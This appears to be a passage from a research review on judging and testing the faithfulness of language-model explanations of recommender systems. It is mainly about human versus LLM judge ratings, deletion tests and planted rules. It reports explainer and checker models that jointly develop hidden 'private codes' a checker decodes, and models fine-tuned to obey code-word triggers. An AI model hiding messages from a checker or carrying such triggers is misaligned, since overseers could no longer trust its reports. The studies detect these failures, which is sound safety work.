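The second column is more useful for choosing between explainers, because the first also reflects how generously each user rates.

GPT-4 did slightly better than the annotators, at less than a quarter of the cost. But a correlation of 0.21 accounts for only about 4% of the variation in users' ratings (0.21² ≈ 0.04). Matching a human annotator is a modest achievement when strangers can hardly tell what will convince a particular person. On transparency, which users rated by whether they understood why they got the film, the annotators did about twice as well as GPT-4 (0.25 against 0.13).

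When Zhang, Sun and colleagues asked GPT-4 about one quality at a time instead of all four together, its average fell from 0.21 to 0.15. Adding one of the user's own earlier ratings to the prompt helped, and averaging several models made the results more stable. *RecGPT Technical Report* found that a ready-made language model was not good enough to judge recommendation texts, including explanations, but that training on human judgements largely fixed this.

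### The explanations people liked best

Kathrin Wardatzky, Oana Inel and colleagues ran a much larger comparison of language-model judges and people in *The Utility of LLMs in Recommender Systems Explanation Evaluation*, for the RecSys conference in September 2026. Their recommender searches a graph of films, people and genres for a path from the user to a new film, and the path shows how the system reached its recommendation. One path goes from the user to *Interstellar*, which the user had watched, then to the drama genre and then to *Dark Water*.

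An open language model, gpt-oss-120b, wrote explanations for 989 recommendations with each of 18 prompts. The prompts combined up to four kinds of information: the user's expertise, the user's viewing history, the recommender's path (usually with a description of the method), and the goal of making the system transparent. Eleven of the 18 prompts contained nothing about the recommender. When a prompt had no information about the user's preferences, gpt-oss made up a viewing history or a favourite genre. When a prompt had both the history and the path, gpt-oss used the path but not the history.

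Fourteen language models rated all these explanations on six statements, from 1 ("not at all") to 5 ("fully agree"). Repeated runs brought the total to nearly nine million ratings. The statements covered satisfaction, transparency, understanding, persuasiveness, the quality of the recommendation, and *scrutability*, which here means that the explanation would help the reader notice a wrong recommendation. Then 216 people rated 100 explanations from five of the prompts. Each person read eight explanations from the same prompt, so each explanation had about 17 raters.

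| What the prompt contained besides the film | User's history? | System's path? | People | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| lay reader, transparency goal | no | no | 3.63 | 3.55 |
| lay reader, history, transparency goal | yes | no | 3.57 | 3.54 |
| lay reader, history | yes | no | 3.49 | 3.47 |
| history | yes | no | 3.49 | 3.58 |
| path | no | yes | 3.12 | 2.61 |

People gave their highest ratings to explanations from a prompt with neither the history nor the path, so anything these texts said about the user's tastes was a guess. People and judges both gave their lowest ratings to the path-based explanations, the only ones based on what the recommender had done. The top four averages are so close that their order means little, but the gap below them is large. Judges rated the path-based explanations 0.94 points below the first row, compared with 0.51 for people.

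People rated scrutability highest of the six, at 3.78 on average. They felt that the explanations would help them catch the system's mistakes, although four of the five prompts contained nothing about how the system worked. Wardatzky and colleagues note that the participants were rating recommendations made for somebody else, and might have spotted false claims more easily in explanations of their own recommendations.

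### Length as a rival cause

The path-based explanations were also by far the shortest of the 18 types. They averaged 28 words in a single sentence, while the longest type averaged about 150 words. Across the explanations that people rated, the rank correlation between word count and rating was 0.46 for people and 0.51 for judges. The path-based explanations may have been rated lower because of their length alone.

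We can't tell from the correlation whether length itself affected ratings, because a fifth of the texts in the user study were path-based, and these were short. If readers disliked them for a reason other than their length, length would still appear to matter. It would help to know the correlation within each prompt type.

A little evidence suggests that length doesn't fully explain the language-model judges' ratings. Some prompts combined the path with the history and a description of the recommender. The resulting explanations were longer than the baseline's but still about the path, because gpt-oss ignored the history. The judges rated them only about 0.25 points above the baseline, while the four types without the path scored at least 0.87 points above it. People rated none of the longer path-based explanations, so we don't know whether length fully explains their ratings. A fair test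 would cut every type of explanation to one sentence of about 28 words.

The true reason may also be weak. "You watched *Interstellar*, which is a drama, and so is this" accurately reports the path, but it wouldn't make many people want to see *Dark Water*. An explainer that is free to invent reasons can give a more persuasive one.

*Contextualizing Recommendation Explanations with LLMs* (Feng, Feuerriegel and Shrestha, 2025), which appeared at the ICWSM conference in May 2026, compared two kinds of explanation of roughly equal length, each limited to 100 words. In the experiment, 759 Americans ticked the films they had seen on a list of popular ones, and GPT-4 Turbo recommended others. One group got no explanation, another got a generic explanation of what was good about the film, and a third got a contextualised explanation that linked the recommended film to ones they had ticked. Participants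 rated several statements from 1 to 7.

| Average rating | None | Generic | Contextualised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding and trust | 4.94 | 4.97 | 5.38 |
| Persuasion and satisfaction | 5.05 | 4.99 | 5.19 |
| Practical help in deciding | 5.32 | 5.34 | 5.44 |
| Willingness to watch the film | 4.61 | 4.36 | 4.85 |

The two kinds of explanation were similar in length, but only the contextualised kind improved on having none, so content mattered. Generic explanations made people less willing to watch the film, although this effect was no longer statistically significant once Feng and colleagues allowed for differences between participants.

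The first column shows that people who saw no explanation still gave 4.94 out of 7 to a group of statements that includes understanding what the recommendation is based on. A high transparency rating is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how people rate the same recommendation with no explanation. In interviews, many participants said things that showed they had judged the film and the explanation together. The film's genre affected willingness to watch more than the explanation did, with comedies about 0.4 points below adventure films.

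The experiment also did not test whether the contextualised explanations were faithful. Participants had only ticked the films they had seen, but GPT-4 Turbo tended to treat these as films they liked. In a dissertation covering films, songs and books, Silva (2025) found that people did not consistently rate preference-based explanations above generic ones, and that the explanations often failed a test of faithfulness.

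### Agreement on order, but not on ratings

Wardatzky and colleagues measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which works for any number of raters:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the average disagreement between ratings of the same explanation, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the ratings were shuffled among explanations. Alpha is 1 when raters agree perfectly and about 0 when their agreement is at chance level. Researchers usually want an alpha of at least 0.67 before drawing even tentative conclusions.

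The judges' alpha was far below that. It was at most 0.30, for the quality of the recommendation, and zero or lower for scrutability. They agreed much more on order. Kendall's tau is the share of item pairs that two raters put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. It averaged 0.66 over the 91 pairs of judges, which means two judges chose the same order about 83% of the time, ignoring ties. So some judges give higher scores than others, but they tend to rank the explanations similarly.

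The people hardly agreed at all. Alpha ranged from 0.04 to 0.11 depending on the prompt, and tau from 0.08 to 0.24. This isn't necessarily a fault in the ratings, because "the explanation convinces me to watch the film" can be true for one person and false for another. But it does mean that a handful of raters can't rank explanations reliably. A standard formula gives the reliability of an average over k raters:

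reliability = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α)

With an alpha of 0.08, averaging the ratings of three people gives a reliability of about 0.21, and averaging those of 17 people gives about 0.60. Averaging may also explain why the best judge, a fast version of Grok 4.1, had an alpha of 0.45 with the human results even though people agreed so little with one another.

A language model used as a judge can also give different ratings when asked the same question again. When Wardatzky and colleagues allowed a little randomness in the output and asked each question five times, eight of the 14 judges gave the same rating all five times in fewer than half of the cases.

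### Biases of language-model judges

A judge's preferences can favour one explainer over another for reasons unrelated to quality. *Judging the Judges* (2026) compared five language models and found that most preferred longer answers, while Claude Sonnet 4 preferred concise ones. Some models also favour text from their own family, though this varies. In Wardatzky and colleagues' study, gpt-oss wrote all the explanations and was also one of the 14 judges. The problem is milder in RecExplainer, whose hybrid and intention variants learned to summarise users from texts GPT-4 had written. GPT-4 then graded these variants partly on their user summaries. This can't have decided the ranking, because the intention variant came last.

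*How Prompting Shapes LLM-Generated Explanations for Recommender Systems*, a May 2026 workshop paper by Oshchepkov and Tommasel, shows how badly a judge can err when it lacks the relevant information. They used fixed templates and four prompting styles to explain recommendations from two personalised recommenders and from one that ranks items by overall popularity. GPT-4.1-mini rated the explanations from 1 to 5. In the most persuasive style, the model wrote as a film or music critic. The table shows some of the ratings for music.

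| Recommender and explanation | Persuasiveness | Transparency | Satisfaction | Average of four ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity, template | 1.97 | 1.01 | 1.97 | 1.93 |
| Popularity, critic | 4.36 | 3.40 | 4.36 | 4.18 |
| Matrix factorisation, template | 3.28 | 3.31 | 3.28 | 3.71 |
| Matrix factorisation, critic | 4.78 | 3.80 | 4.78 | 4.51 |

The popularity template states that the track is popular, which is the only reason it was recommended. The template got 1.01 for transparency, almost the lowest possible score. The critic's text, which could connect the track to the user's tastes, got 3.40, although the recommender did not use those tastes. The judge received the user's profile, the item and the explanation but apparently not the recommender's method, so it could not check which text described the method correctly.

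The ratings for persuasiveness and satisfaction are also identical in all four rows, and nearly so in the rest of the results, so the judge's ratings of four qualities may not be four separate measurements. The study had no human raters, and GPT-4.1-mini also wrote the explanations in the table. Oshchepkov and Tommasel acknowledge that the judge may be biased towards its own model family. They conclude that designers could treat recommending and explaining as separate problems, but warn that fluent explanations of impersonal recommendations may persuade people too well.

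### What ratings measure that fidelity tests do not

Ratings are still the right way to find out whether people understand an explanation and find it helpful in choosing a film. A deletion test can't establish this, though it can establish that two thrillers led the recommender to suggest a comedy. In a 2024 user study described in the review *On Explaining Recommendations with Large Language Models* (2024), 97 people preferred explanations by a language model to more conventional ones, partly for their detail and background information. Someone deciding what to watch may reasonably care more about these than about how the recommender computed its suggestion.

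*The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix controls the quality of its recommendation explanations with language-model judges. The explanations are short texts that compare a recommended title with one the member has watched, for example by genre and tone. A language model writes hundreds of thousands of them a week, and the judges check each against three compulsory criteria, which Netflix keeps confidential. If a text fails, the model that wrote it receives the judge's reason and tries again, up to three times, after which the system drops the text.

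The judges' instructions began as guidelines that Netflix's writing experts wrote for human raters. Netflix then refined them using about 900 examples that people had passed or failed, with a written reason for each failure. During this tuning, a second language model compared the judge's reason for rejecting a text with the human one. A correct rejection for the wrong reason counted as an error, because it would lead the writer to fix the wrong thing. On 300 pairs of reasons, the second model agreed with human raters 98.6% of the time.

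Each week at least three people rate a fresh sample of about 300 texts, and the majority decides which are acceptable. Netflix then compares the judge with the individual raters on measures such as the share of bad texts they catch. For each measure M, the judge J has to satisfy

M(J) ≥ mean of M over the raters − 2 × standard deviation

The judge therefore gets more leeway on samples that people find difficult, but even a poor judge can pass if people disagree widely.

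Kong and colleagues consider good ratings necessary but not sufficient, so they also tested whether the explanations changed what people did. For five weeks, tens of millions of members either saw explanations in the mobile app or saw none. The explanations shifted viewing towards titles that members hadn't watched before by 0.2% and raised the number of sessions in which they found something to play by 0.3%. Both effects were small but statistically significant. Because the comparison was with no explanation, it doesn't show how much the judges contributed. The writer works from information about the two titles and receives nothing from the model that ranks them, so its explanations can help members choose without being faithful to the ranking.

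People can also rate an explanation more highly without changing what they choose. Halimeh, Jannach and Müller (2026), in *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations*, ran two randomised studies in which 529 people chose an instant coffee or a hotel. Explanations that plainly mentioned sustainability got better ratings than those that left it out, but people's choices stayed essentially the same. When the explanations framed the same information more persuasively, 69% of choices were sustainable, and when they appealed to what other people choose, 67% were.

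## When the explainer cannot itself be inspected

Most language-model explanations of a recommender depend on several models, and nobody can inspect how any of them produces its output. With RecExplainer, SASRec computes a score, a fine-tuned language model imitates the resulting prediction and writes a reason for it, and GPT-4 grades the reason. The grade is evidence about SASRec only if every earlier step worked. In the five-film example, where the thrillers C and D keep a 1990s comedy on the list, each step can fail without anyone noticing.

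| Step | Possible failure | A check that would miss it |
|---|---|---|
| the surrogate copies the recommender | the surrogate relies on the comedies A and B | agreement on the histories in the log |
| the surrogate writes a reason | the surrogate relies on A and B, but the text cites the drama E | a fact check, since the user did watch E |
| the judge grades the reason | the judge prefers "you like 1990s comedies" because it would have written that itself | a second judge with the same preference |

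Two models can produce the same output for different reasons, so the surrogate may already be wrong about why the comedy is on the list. The step from the surrogate to its written explanation has received less attention. Nothing in RecExplainer's training makes the reason it writes match whatever produced its "yes" or "no".

Two failures can also cancel out. The surrogate may rely on the comedies when the recommender relies on the thrillers, yet produce text that happens to cite the thrillers. That text is faithful to the recommender even though it is wrong about the surrogate. It would pass a deletion test on the recommender, but a developer would have little reason to trust the surrogate's next explanation.

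Deleting the cited film from both models' inputs would help locate the fault. If the deletion changes the surrogate's answer but not SASRec's, the surrogate probably bases its answer on different evidence than SASRec does. If it changes neither answer, the explanation may be wrong about both models, unless another film can take the deleted one's place. The probability the language model assigns to "yes" would be a finer measure than its answer.

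### When a second model helps

A second language model can filter out unfaithful explanations, but it may miss those that rest on an assumption it shares with the explainer. Suppose that 80 of 100 explanations are faithful, and that the checker accepts 80% of the faithful ones and 20% of the others. It passes 64 faithful explanations and 4 unfaithful ones, so 94% of those that pass are faithful. But if both models assume that people are recommended comedies because they like comedies, the checker might accept all 20 unfaithful explanations. Then only 64 of the 84 that pass are faithful, or 76%, compared with 80% without a checker.

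The checker's verdicts don't show which of these cases applies. To find out, someone has to test the checker on explanations already known to be false, so adding it has moved the problem from one model to another.

*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) shows that a checker can fail badly when it is trained together with the explainer. The paper studies a natural-language autoencoder, in which one language model describes the activations of a target model (the numbers it computes internally while processing a text) and a second tries to rebuild the activations from the description. Users treat a good reconstruction as a sign that the description is faithful, much as in ELM's semantic consistency test.

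Dingeto generated texts from templates, so the true content was known exactly. In all five standard training runs, the two models developed "private codes", which are false statements that the reconstruction depends on. For example, one model might always write "mirror" for a lamp, and the other might learn to read it as "lamp". In the parts of the descriptions with codes, altering a claim made the reconstruction clearly worse in 53% to 89% of cases. A separately trained reconstructor exposed the codes, because this figure fell to between 8% and 23% while the true claims still affected the reconstruction.

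A publicly released autoencoder for the language model Qwen-2.5-7B had a different weakness. Its reconstructions scored 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but they detectably depended on only about 2% of the specific claims in the descriptions. The test misses some real dependence, so 2% is a lower bound. Even so, most of the score seems to come from the general subject of the text, and a false detail barely lowers it.

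Independence alone isn't enough, because the checker also needs evidence. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Pando*, prove a limit on how much an extra signal W can help someone predict a model's output Y for a new input X:

0 ≤ Acc(D, V, W) − Acc(D, V) ≤ √(½ × I(Y; W | D, V, X))

Here D is a set of the model's earlier answers, V is its explanation, and Acc is the best accuracy anyone could reach with the evidence in brackets. I measures how much information W carries about Y beyond D, V and X. If W adds nothing, I is 0 and so is the largest possible gain in accuracy. A second language model that gets the same history, item and verdict as the explainer has no new evidence about SASRec. It may still help in practice by reasoning better about the same evidence, since real readers fall short of the best possible accuracy.

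A checker is more useful when the question is simpler. Judging whether an explanation is faithful requires knowing the recommender's reasons, but a checker can list the films an explanation cites just by reading it. A program can then delete those films from the viewing history and rerun the recommender. Questions with a short list of possible answers are also easier to handle. Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp (2026), in *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation*, studied activation oracles, language models that answer questions about another model's activations. The oracles had to find a secret word that fine-tuning had put into the other model. When the possible words were known in advance, scoring each of them gave the confidence that best matched how often the oracle was right. For the question of which film mattered most, the viewing history already provides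 such a list.

When the oracle has to answer in free text, Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp recommend asking twenty times and measuring how often the answers agree. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports results for this approach on a similar task. The oracle was right 46.6% of the time overall and 94.3% of the time when at least eight of ten answers agreed, but only 19.4% of cases met that threshold. Repetition removes guesses that vary between attempts, but it wouldn't remove a fixed assumption that comedies lead to comedies, because the model would give that answer all ten times.

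### Language models that describe other models

Explainers such as ELM and RecExplainer's intention variant turn a recommender's embeddings into text. Researchers have studied this kind of step most closely when the model being explained is itself a language model. This is true of all the studies below, so their results apply to recommenders only by analogy.

In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025) asked whether descriptions of a target model's activations contain anything that a reader couldn't get from the target's input. They tested Patchscopes, which inserts one of the target's activations into a second language model without training that model for the task, and LIT, which fine-tunes the second model to answer questions about many activations at once. As a baseline, they gave the second model the original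 text and no activations.

On questions such as which currency a country uses, the baseline did at least as well as LIT and Patchscopes. With Llama 3.1 8B, the baseline and LIT both averaged 64%, and Patchscopes averaged 38%. A good score on these questions therefore can't show that a method reads the target model's knowledge, because the describing model may be recovering the input from the activations and answering from its own knowledge.

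To separate the two sources, they fine-tuned the target on biographies of invented people. In the first version, each person's country and tastes fitted the name. In the second, they shuffled these attributes among the people. In the third, they made up both the names and the attributes. The table shows how often each method gave the country that the target had learned.

| What the target had learned | Baseline, text only | Patchscopes | LIT |
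|---|---|---|---|
| attributes that fit the names | 36% | 17% | 72% |
| shuffled attributes | 2% | 9% | 3% |
| made-up names and attributes | 0% | 0% | 0% |

LIT seemed to perform well when the country could be guessed from the name, but failed otherwise. In the third version, both methods scored zero on all six attributes, even though the target model had learned them.

In the reverse test, Millicent Li and colleagues taught made-up facts to the describing model and applied it to a target that had never learned them. A faithful method should have scored zero, but LIT scored between 12% and 45%, depending on the attribute. Some of this could be guessing, since each attribute had at most ten possible values, but those values can only have come from the describing model.

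An explainer of SASRec could fail in the same way. RecExplainer's hybrid variant could write a sensible explanation from the titles in its prompt without using SASRec's embedding of the user. One test would be to keep the titles and swap in another user's embedding. If the explanation stayed the same, it would not depend on what SASRec had computed for this user.

In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Belinda Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) got better results by training explainers on the outcomes of experiments. In one task, the target model, Qwen3-8B, answered a multiple-choice question that came with a hint such as "Hint: B". The researchers removed the hint, recorded the new answer, and trained explainers to predict whether and how the answer would change. In another, they replaced some of the target's activations and trained explainers to predict the effect.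 The table shows how often a prediction was completely right.

| Explainer of Qwen3-8B | Removing the hint | Replacing activations |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 83.4% | 64.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, trained | 58.1% | 54.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 8.9% | 5.0% |

Training clearly helps an outside model learn a good deal about the target, but a copy of the target did better. Belinda Li and colleagues attribute this to privileged access, meaning a model can use information about its own workings that others lack. Part of the advantage may come from sharing the target's activation format. When they had explainers describe the internal features of Llama-3.1-8B, a copy of that model scored 76 out of 100 and the much larger Llama-3.1-70B scored 64. The larger model reached 74 after extra training aligned the two models' activations.

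Later studies disagree about privileged access. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* found that self-explanations had a small advantage, even over explanations from stronger models. *Would this change your answer?* trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B to predict how changes to a prompt would affect their own answers and each other's. Each was as good at predicting these effects for the other model as that model was for itself. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a possible explanation for a self-prediction advantage other than privileged access, which is that models are better at predicting models similar to themselves, and each model is most similar to itself. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that privileged access is possible for some tasks under favourable conditions, but neither universal nor reliable.

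An explainer of SASRec has none of these possible advantages. The closest comparison is the outsider's row in the table, but even there both models were language models that process the same kind of text. However, this kind of training data would be easy to produce for SASRec. One could delete films from thousands of histories, record how the list changes, and train the explainer to predict the changes. None of RecExplainer's six training tasks does this.

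### Exact answers about small decision problems

Some researchers avoid using a model as the judge by choosing problems whose answers a program can compute. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) tests language models as explainers of policies, which are rules that choose an action in each situation, such as which way to move a robot. The seven decision problems include a slippery four-by-four grid, the river crossing with a wolf, a goat and a cabbage, and a small stock market.

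A model checker is a program that examines every possible situation and calculates exact probabilities. For each state s and action a, it computes

Q(s, a) = the chance of reaching the goal after taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible from then on

The best action is the one with the highest Q. The language models had to name the best and worst actions, rank all the actions, estimate the chance of success, and recognise dead ends and states that every successful route passes through. A program compared their answers with the exact ones. Gross and Spieker chose up to 20 states for each type of question, favouring states they expected to be hard.

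Qwen3.5 passed 85% of the tests, Gemma 4 31B passed 70%, and the small Gemma 3 1B passed 43%, while random answers passed 51%. The 43% is unreliable because the averages weight every type of question equally, and two types seem to rest on a single case in several of the problems, where every score is exactly 0 or 1. These are the questions about which of two states is more promising and which is safer. Without them, the published figures average about 49% for Gemma 3 1B and 47% for random answers, so the model was probably guessing rather than doing worse than chance. Even Qwen3.5's scores varied widely, from 99% on the river crossing to 59% on a job-scheduling problem.

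According to Gross and Spieker, passing is a necessary condition for faithfulness. If an explanation is "the robot went right because that is the safest way", the explainer must be able to identify the safest way. An explainer that gets such facts wrong will give false reasons even for a perfect policy. But the condition applies only to explanations that appeal to what is best. "The robot goes right in every state" could be a faithful explanation from a model that cannot locate the goal.

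An explainer can pass these tests and still give the wrong reason for an action, because the questions are about the best possible behaviour, not about why a particular policy acts as it does. For example, if a badly trained robot always goes right, right may happen to be the best move in a given state. An explainer that passed every test could correctly work out that right is safest and give that as the reason, even though the robot goes right regardless of safety.

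Gross and Spieker note that a model checker could also answer questions about one fixed policy. Running a frozen recommender on an altered history gives the exact answer without a model checker. A question such as "Would the comedy stay on the list without C and D?" is as easy to grade as a question about the grid, and it concerns the recommender's actual behaviour.

### Choices like sums, explanations about averages

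Waterschoot, Tintarev and Barile (2025), in *Consistent Explainers or Unreliable Narrators?*, compared what language models chose with how they described the choice. They invented 1,500 groups of four people, with random ratings from 0 to 100 for 25, 50 or 75 items. They asked each of four small open models to recommend ten items to every group and explain the procedure. Each model was explaining its own recommendations, so the study tests self-description without a surrogate.

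The researchers compared the models' choices with standard rules for combining people's preferences, using NDCG@10, where 1 is a perfect match. For Llama 3.1, Mistral NeMo and Phi-4, the closest match was usually the rule that adds up each item's ratings. With 25 items, Llama 3.1 scored 0.92 against this rule, compared with 0.67 for a random list. However, the models' explanations mostly described averaging. Phi-4 mentioned it in 94% to 99% of its explanations, depending on the number of items.

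This looks like a mismatch, but in this experiment it can't be one. All four people rated every item, so each average is just the sum divided by four, and both rules give the same ranking. The rules can differ only when some ratings are missing, as in this invented group of three:

| Film | Ann | Ben | Cleo | Sum | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 5 | 5 | – | 10 | 5 |
| Y | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | 4 |

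A model that adds up ratings should recommend Y, and a model that averages them should recommend X. If a model recommended Y and explained that Y had the highest average, the explanation would be false. Removing some ratings from the original groups would let the study test properly for such false explanations.

Gemma 3 is a better candidate for a real mismatch. With 25 items, its choices were closest to the rule that picks the items with the highest single rating (0.95, compared with 0.91 for sums), but 74% of its explanations mentioned averaging. However, the gap between the two scores is small and disappeared with 75 items. The two rules often pick the same items, so cases where they disagree would be more informative.

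Many explanations also cited criteria that are hard to reconcile with the data. The items had no titles or genres, only numbers such as "Item 12", yet the share of Mistral NeMo's explanations that mentioned diversity rose from 11% with 25 items to 64% with 75. Waterschoot and colleagues suggest that the models may have been combining several criteria, which could explain why their choices matched the sums less well as the number of items grew. Mistakes in adding up 300 ratings would also make the match worse. Llama 3.1's explanations were often too vague to check. With 25 items, 76% of them cited popularity without defining it.

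### Planting a rule in a recommender

Researchers can know a recommender's true reasons if they plant those reasons themselves. For example, they could plant a rule in SASRec that gives a 1990s comedy a bonus when the user's history contains a 1970s thriller. They could then have an explainer describe the recommendations and check whether the explanations identify the thrillers.

One way to plant the rule is to train on invented users who tend to choose a 1990s comedy after watching a 1970s thriller. But SASRec might not learn the rule, or might learn something close to it, such as a link between two particular films. *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) gives an example of a neural network that disagreed with the supposed ground truth behind its data. An explainer that described such a network correctly would be marked wrong. For this reason,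 *The Susceptibility of Example-Based Explainability Methods to Class Outliers* (2024) scores explanations against a planted rule only on the assumption that the model has learned it, which one can check after training.

*Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) gave models instructions to override their usual decision whenever a code word such as "saffron" appeared. A model with 421 million parameters followed the instructions in 0% of cases in one format and 7% in another, while every model with at least 3 billion parameters followed them in 85% to 96% of cases overall. Explaining the small model's decision by the presence of the code word would therefore nearly always have been wrong.

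The other way is to add the rule to the recommender's output:

s′(u, i) = s(u, i) + δ(u, i)

Here s is SASRec's ordinary score, and δ is, say, 0.40 if i is a 1990s comedy and user u has watched a 1970s thriller, and 0 otherwise. The combined system follows the rule by construction, although SASRec's patterns also affect the score. The user embedding doesn't contain the rule, so this version suits explainers that query the system but not those that read embeddings.

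*Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* used this approach on models that predict death or disability after a stroke. It planted one flaw in each of 24 models, such as a risk that was too low for one group of patients or a risk factor with a reversed effect, and mixed them with eight clean models. GPT-6 Astra examined each model three times by running code that queried its predictions. It found the planted flaw in 69 of the 72 runs on flawed models and listed it first in 68 of those. The three runs on each flawed model either all found the flaw or all missed it, so GPT-6 Astra found 23 of the 24 flaws. The one it missed was the smallest of the reversed effects.

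The language model also reported many other problems. A program could check 1,089 of these reports, and 60% failed. Most of the failed reports described something present in the audited model but too small to count, while 15% of all the checkable reports matched nothing the program could find. Runs on clean models produced an average of 17 reports, compared with 10 for runs on flawed models. A developer who didn't check such a list would investigate many trivial or imaginary faults. But the language model had to state each claim in a fixed form, so a program could check it against the audited model without relying on a second language model's opinion.

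A planted rule should also be hard to guess. In *Self-Interpretability* (2025), GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned to choose between options such as flats, loans and holidays using random weights for features like natural light and quiet. They could then report the weights quite accurately. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) explains that common sense can't account for this, because the models' reports before fine-tuning had almost no correlation with the weights (0.10 and −0.01). It leaves open whether fine-tuning also stored a separate fact about the preferences, which the models could repeat without observing how they decide. A surrogate such as RecExplainer could also repeat a stored fact, and its explanation would then be correct without describing its own calculation.

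Pando, a benchmark from Zhong and colleagues, deliberately includes false explanations. It contains 720 small language models, each fine-tuned to answer yes or no according to a hidden decision tree. In one of its three scenarios, the model decides whether to pick a film based on ten features, of which only one to four matter. Some models learned to explain their true rule, some learned to cite unrelated features, and some had no training in explanation. GPT-5.1 saw ten of a model's answers, with or without its explanations, and inferred a rule. GPT-4.1 then used that rule to predict the model's other answers.

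| What the model learned to explain | Correct predictions without its explanations | With its explanations |
|---|---|---|
| its true rule | 73.0% | 81.8% |
| nothing | 75.0% | 76.4% |
| a false rule | 75.0% | 73.1% |

True explanations helped a good deal, and false ones did slight harm. GPT-5.1 could have tested each explanation against ten real answers, but the false ones still led it to cite irrelevant features more often than chance. When explanations were false or missing, only computing gradients reliably helped, a method LXR and SPINRec already use for recommenders. Sparse autoencoders gave no reliable benefit.

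Pando's targets are language models that choose films, not recommenders that learned from viewing histories. *Reasoning-Grounded Natural Language Explanations for Language Models* (2025) is closer to the surrogate's situation because it trains a language model to imitate a decision tree or logistic regression. The original calculation is known, so a program can compare the explanations with it.

### Does success on planted rules carry over?

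One objection is that real recommenders don't follow rules with two or three conditions. SASRec's score for a comedy may depend weakly on dozens of films at once, and it may be impossible to describe that well in a sentence. Pando suggests that the task quickly gets harder as more features matter. Without explanations, predictions based on the best gradient method were 97% correct when one feature mattered and 61% correct when four did.

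Zhong and colleagues reply that failure on a toy problem is still informative, because a method that performs poorly under favourable conditions is unlikely to do well under harder ones. This seems mostly right. Fine-tuning might store a planted rule in an unusual way that some methods can't detect, so one failure doesn't show that a method will fail everywhere. But if an explainer misses a strong, simple rule in a small recommender, a developer has good reason not to rely on it.

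Success is less informative, and there is evidence that it may not carry over. *Would this change your answer?* tested activation oracles, natural-language autoencoders and sparse autoencoders, all of which had helped researchers find habits that fine-tuning had planted in language models. None improved predictions about behaviour that arose naturally. A planted habit often stands out because it appears in the activations as something unrelated to the prompt, such as a secret word. The natural behaviours depended on ordinary features of the prompt, and the tools usually picked up both the feature and the behaviour without linking them. The natural-language autoencoder's descriptions included an explicit causal statement for only 0.6% of the changes that had an effect.

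The flaws in the stroke study were large, and the prompt named the three kinds of problem to look for. A planted bonus of 0.40 could stand out in a recommender in the same way. A harder test would use rules of different strengths, including some no stronger than the patterns SASRec learns by itself, and would leave the kind of rule out of the prompt.

Researchers can also get known answers to check explanations against by testing how an unaltered model behaves, without learning its full reasons. *Would this change your answer?* describes a case in which the language model Gemma 3 misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 attempts. After the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the model made the mistake in one of 30 attempts. Any explanation of the mistake has to fit both results.

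*Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?* applies a similar check to a real recommender, RecPIE. If an explanation mentions a place the user has visited, removing that place from the history should change the prediction more than removing one it doesn't mention. The test leaves the explanation unchanged. Because RecPIE uses its explanations as an input, the removed place may still influence the prediction through the text, so the test could underestimate how much the place matters. SASRec avoids this problem because it never receives the explanation.
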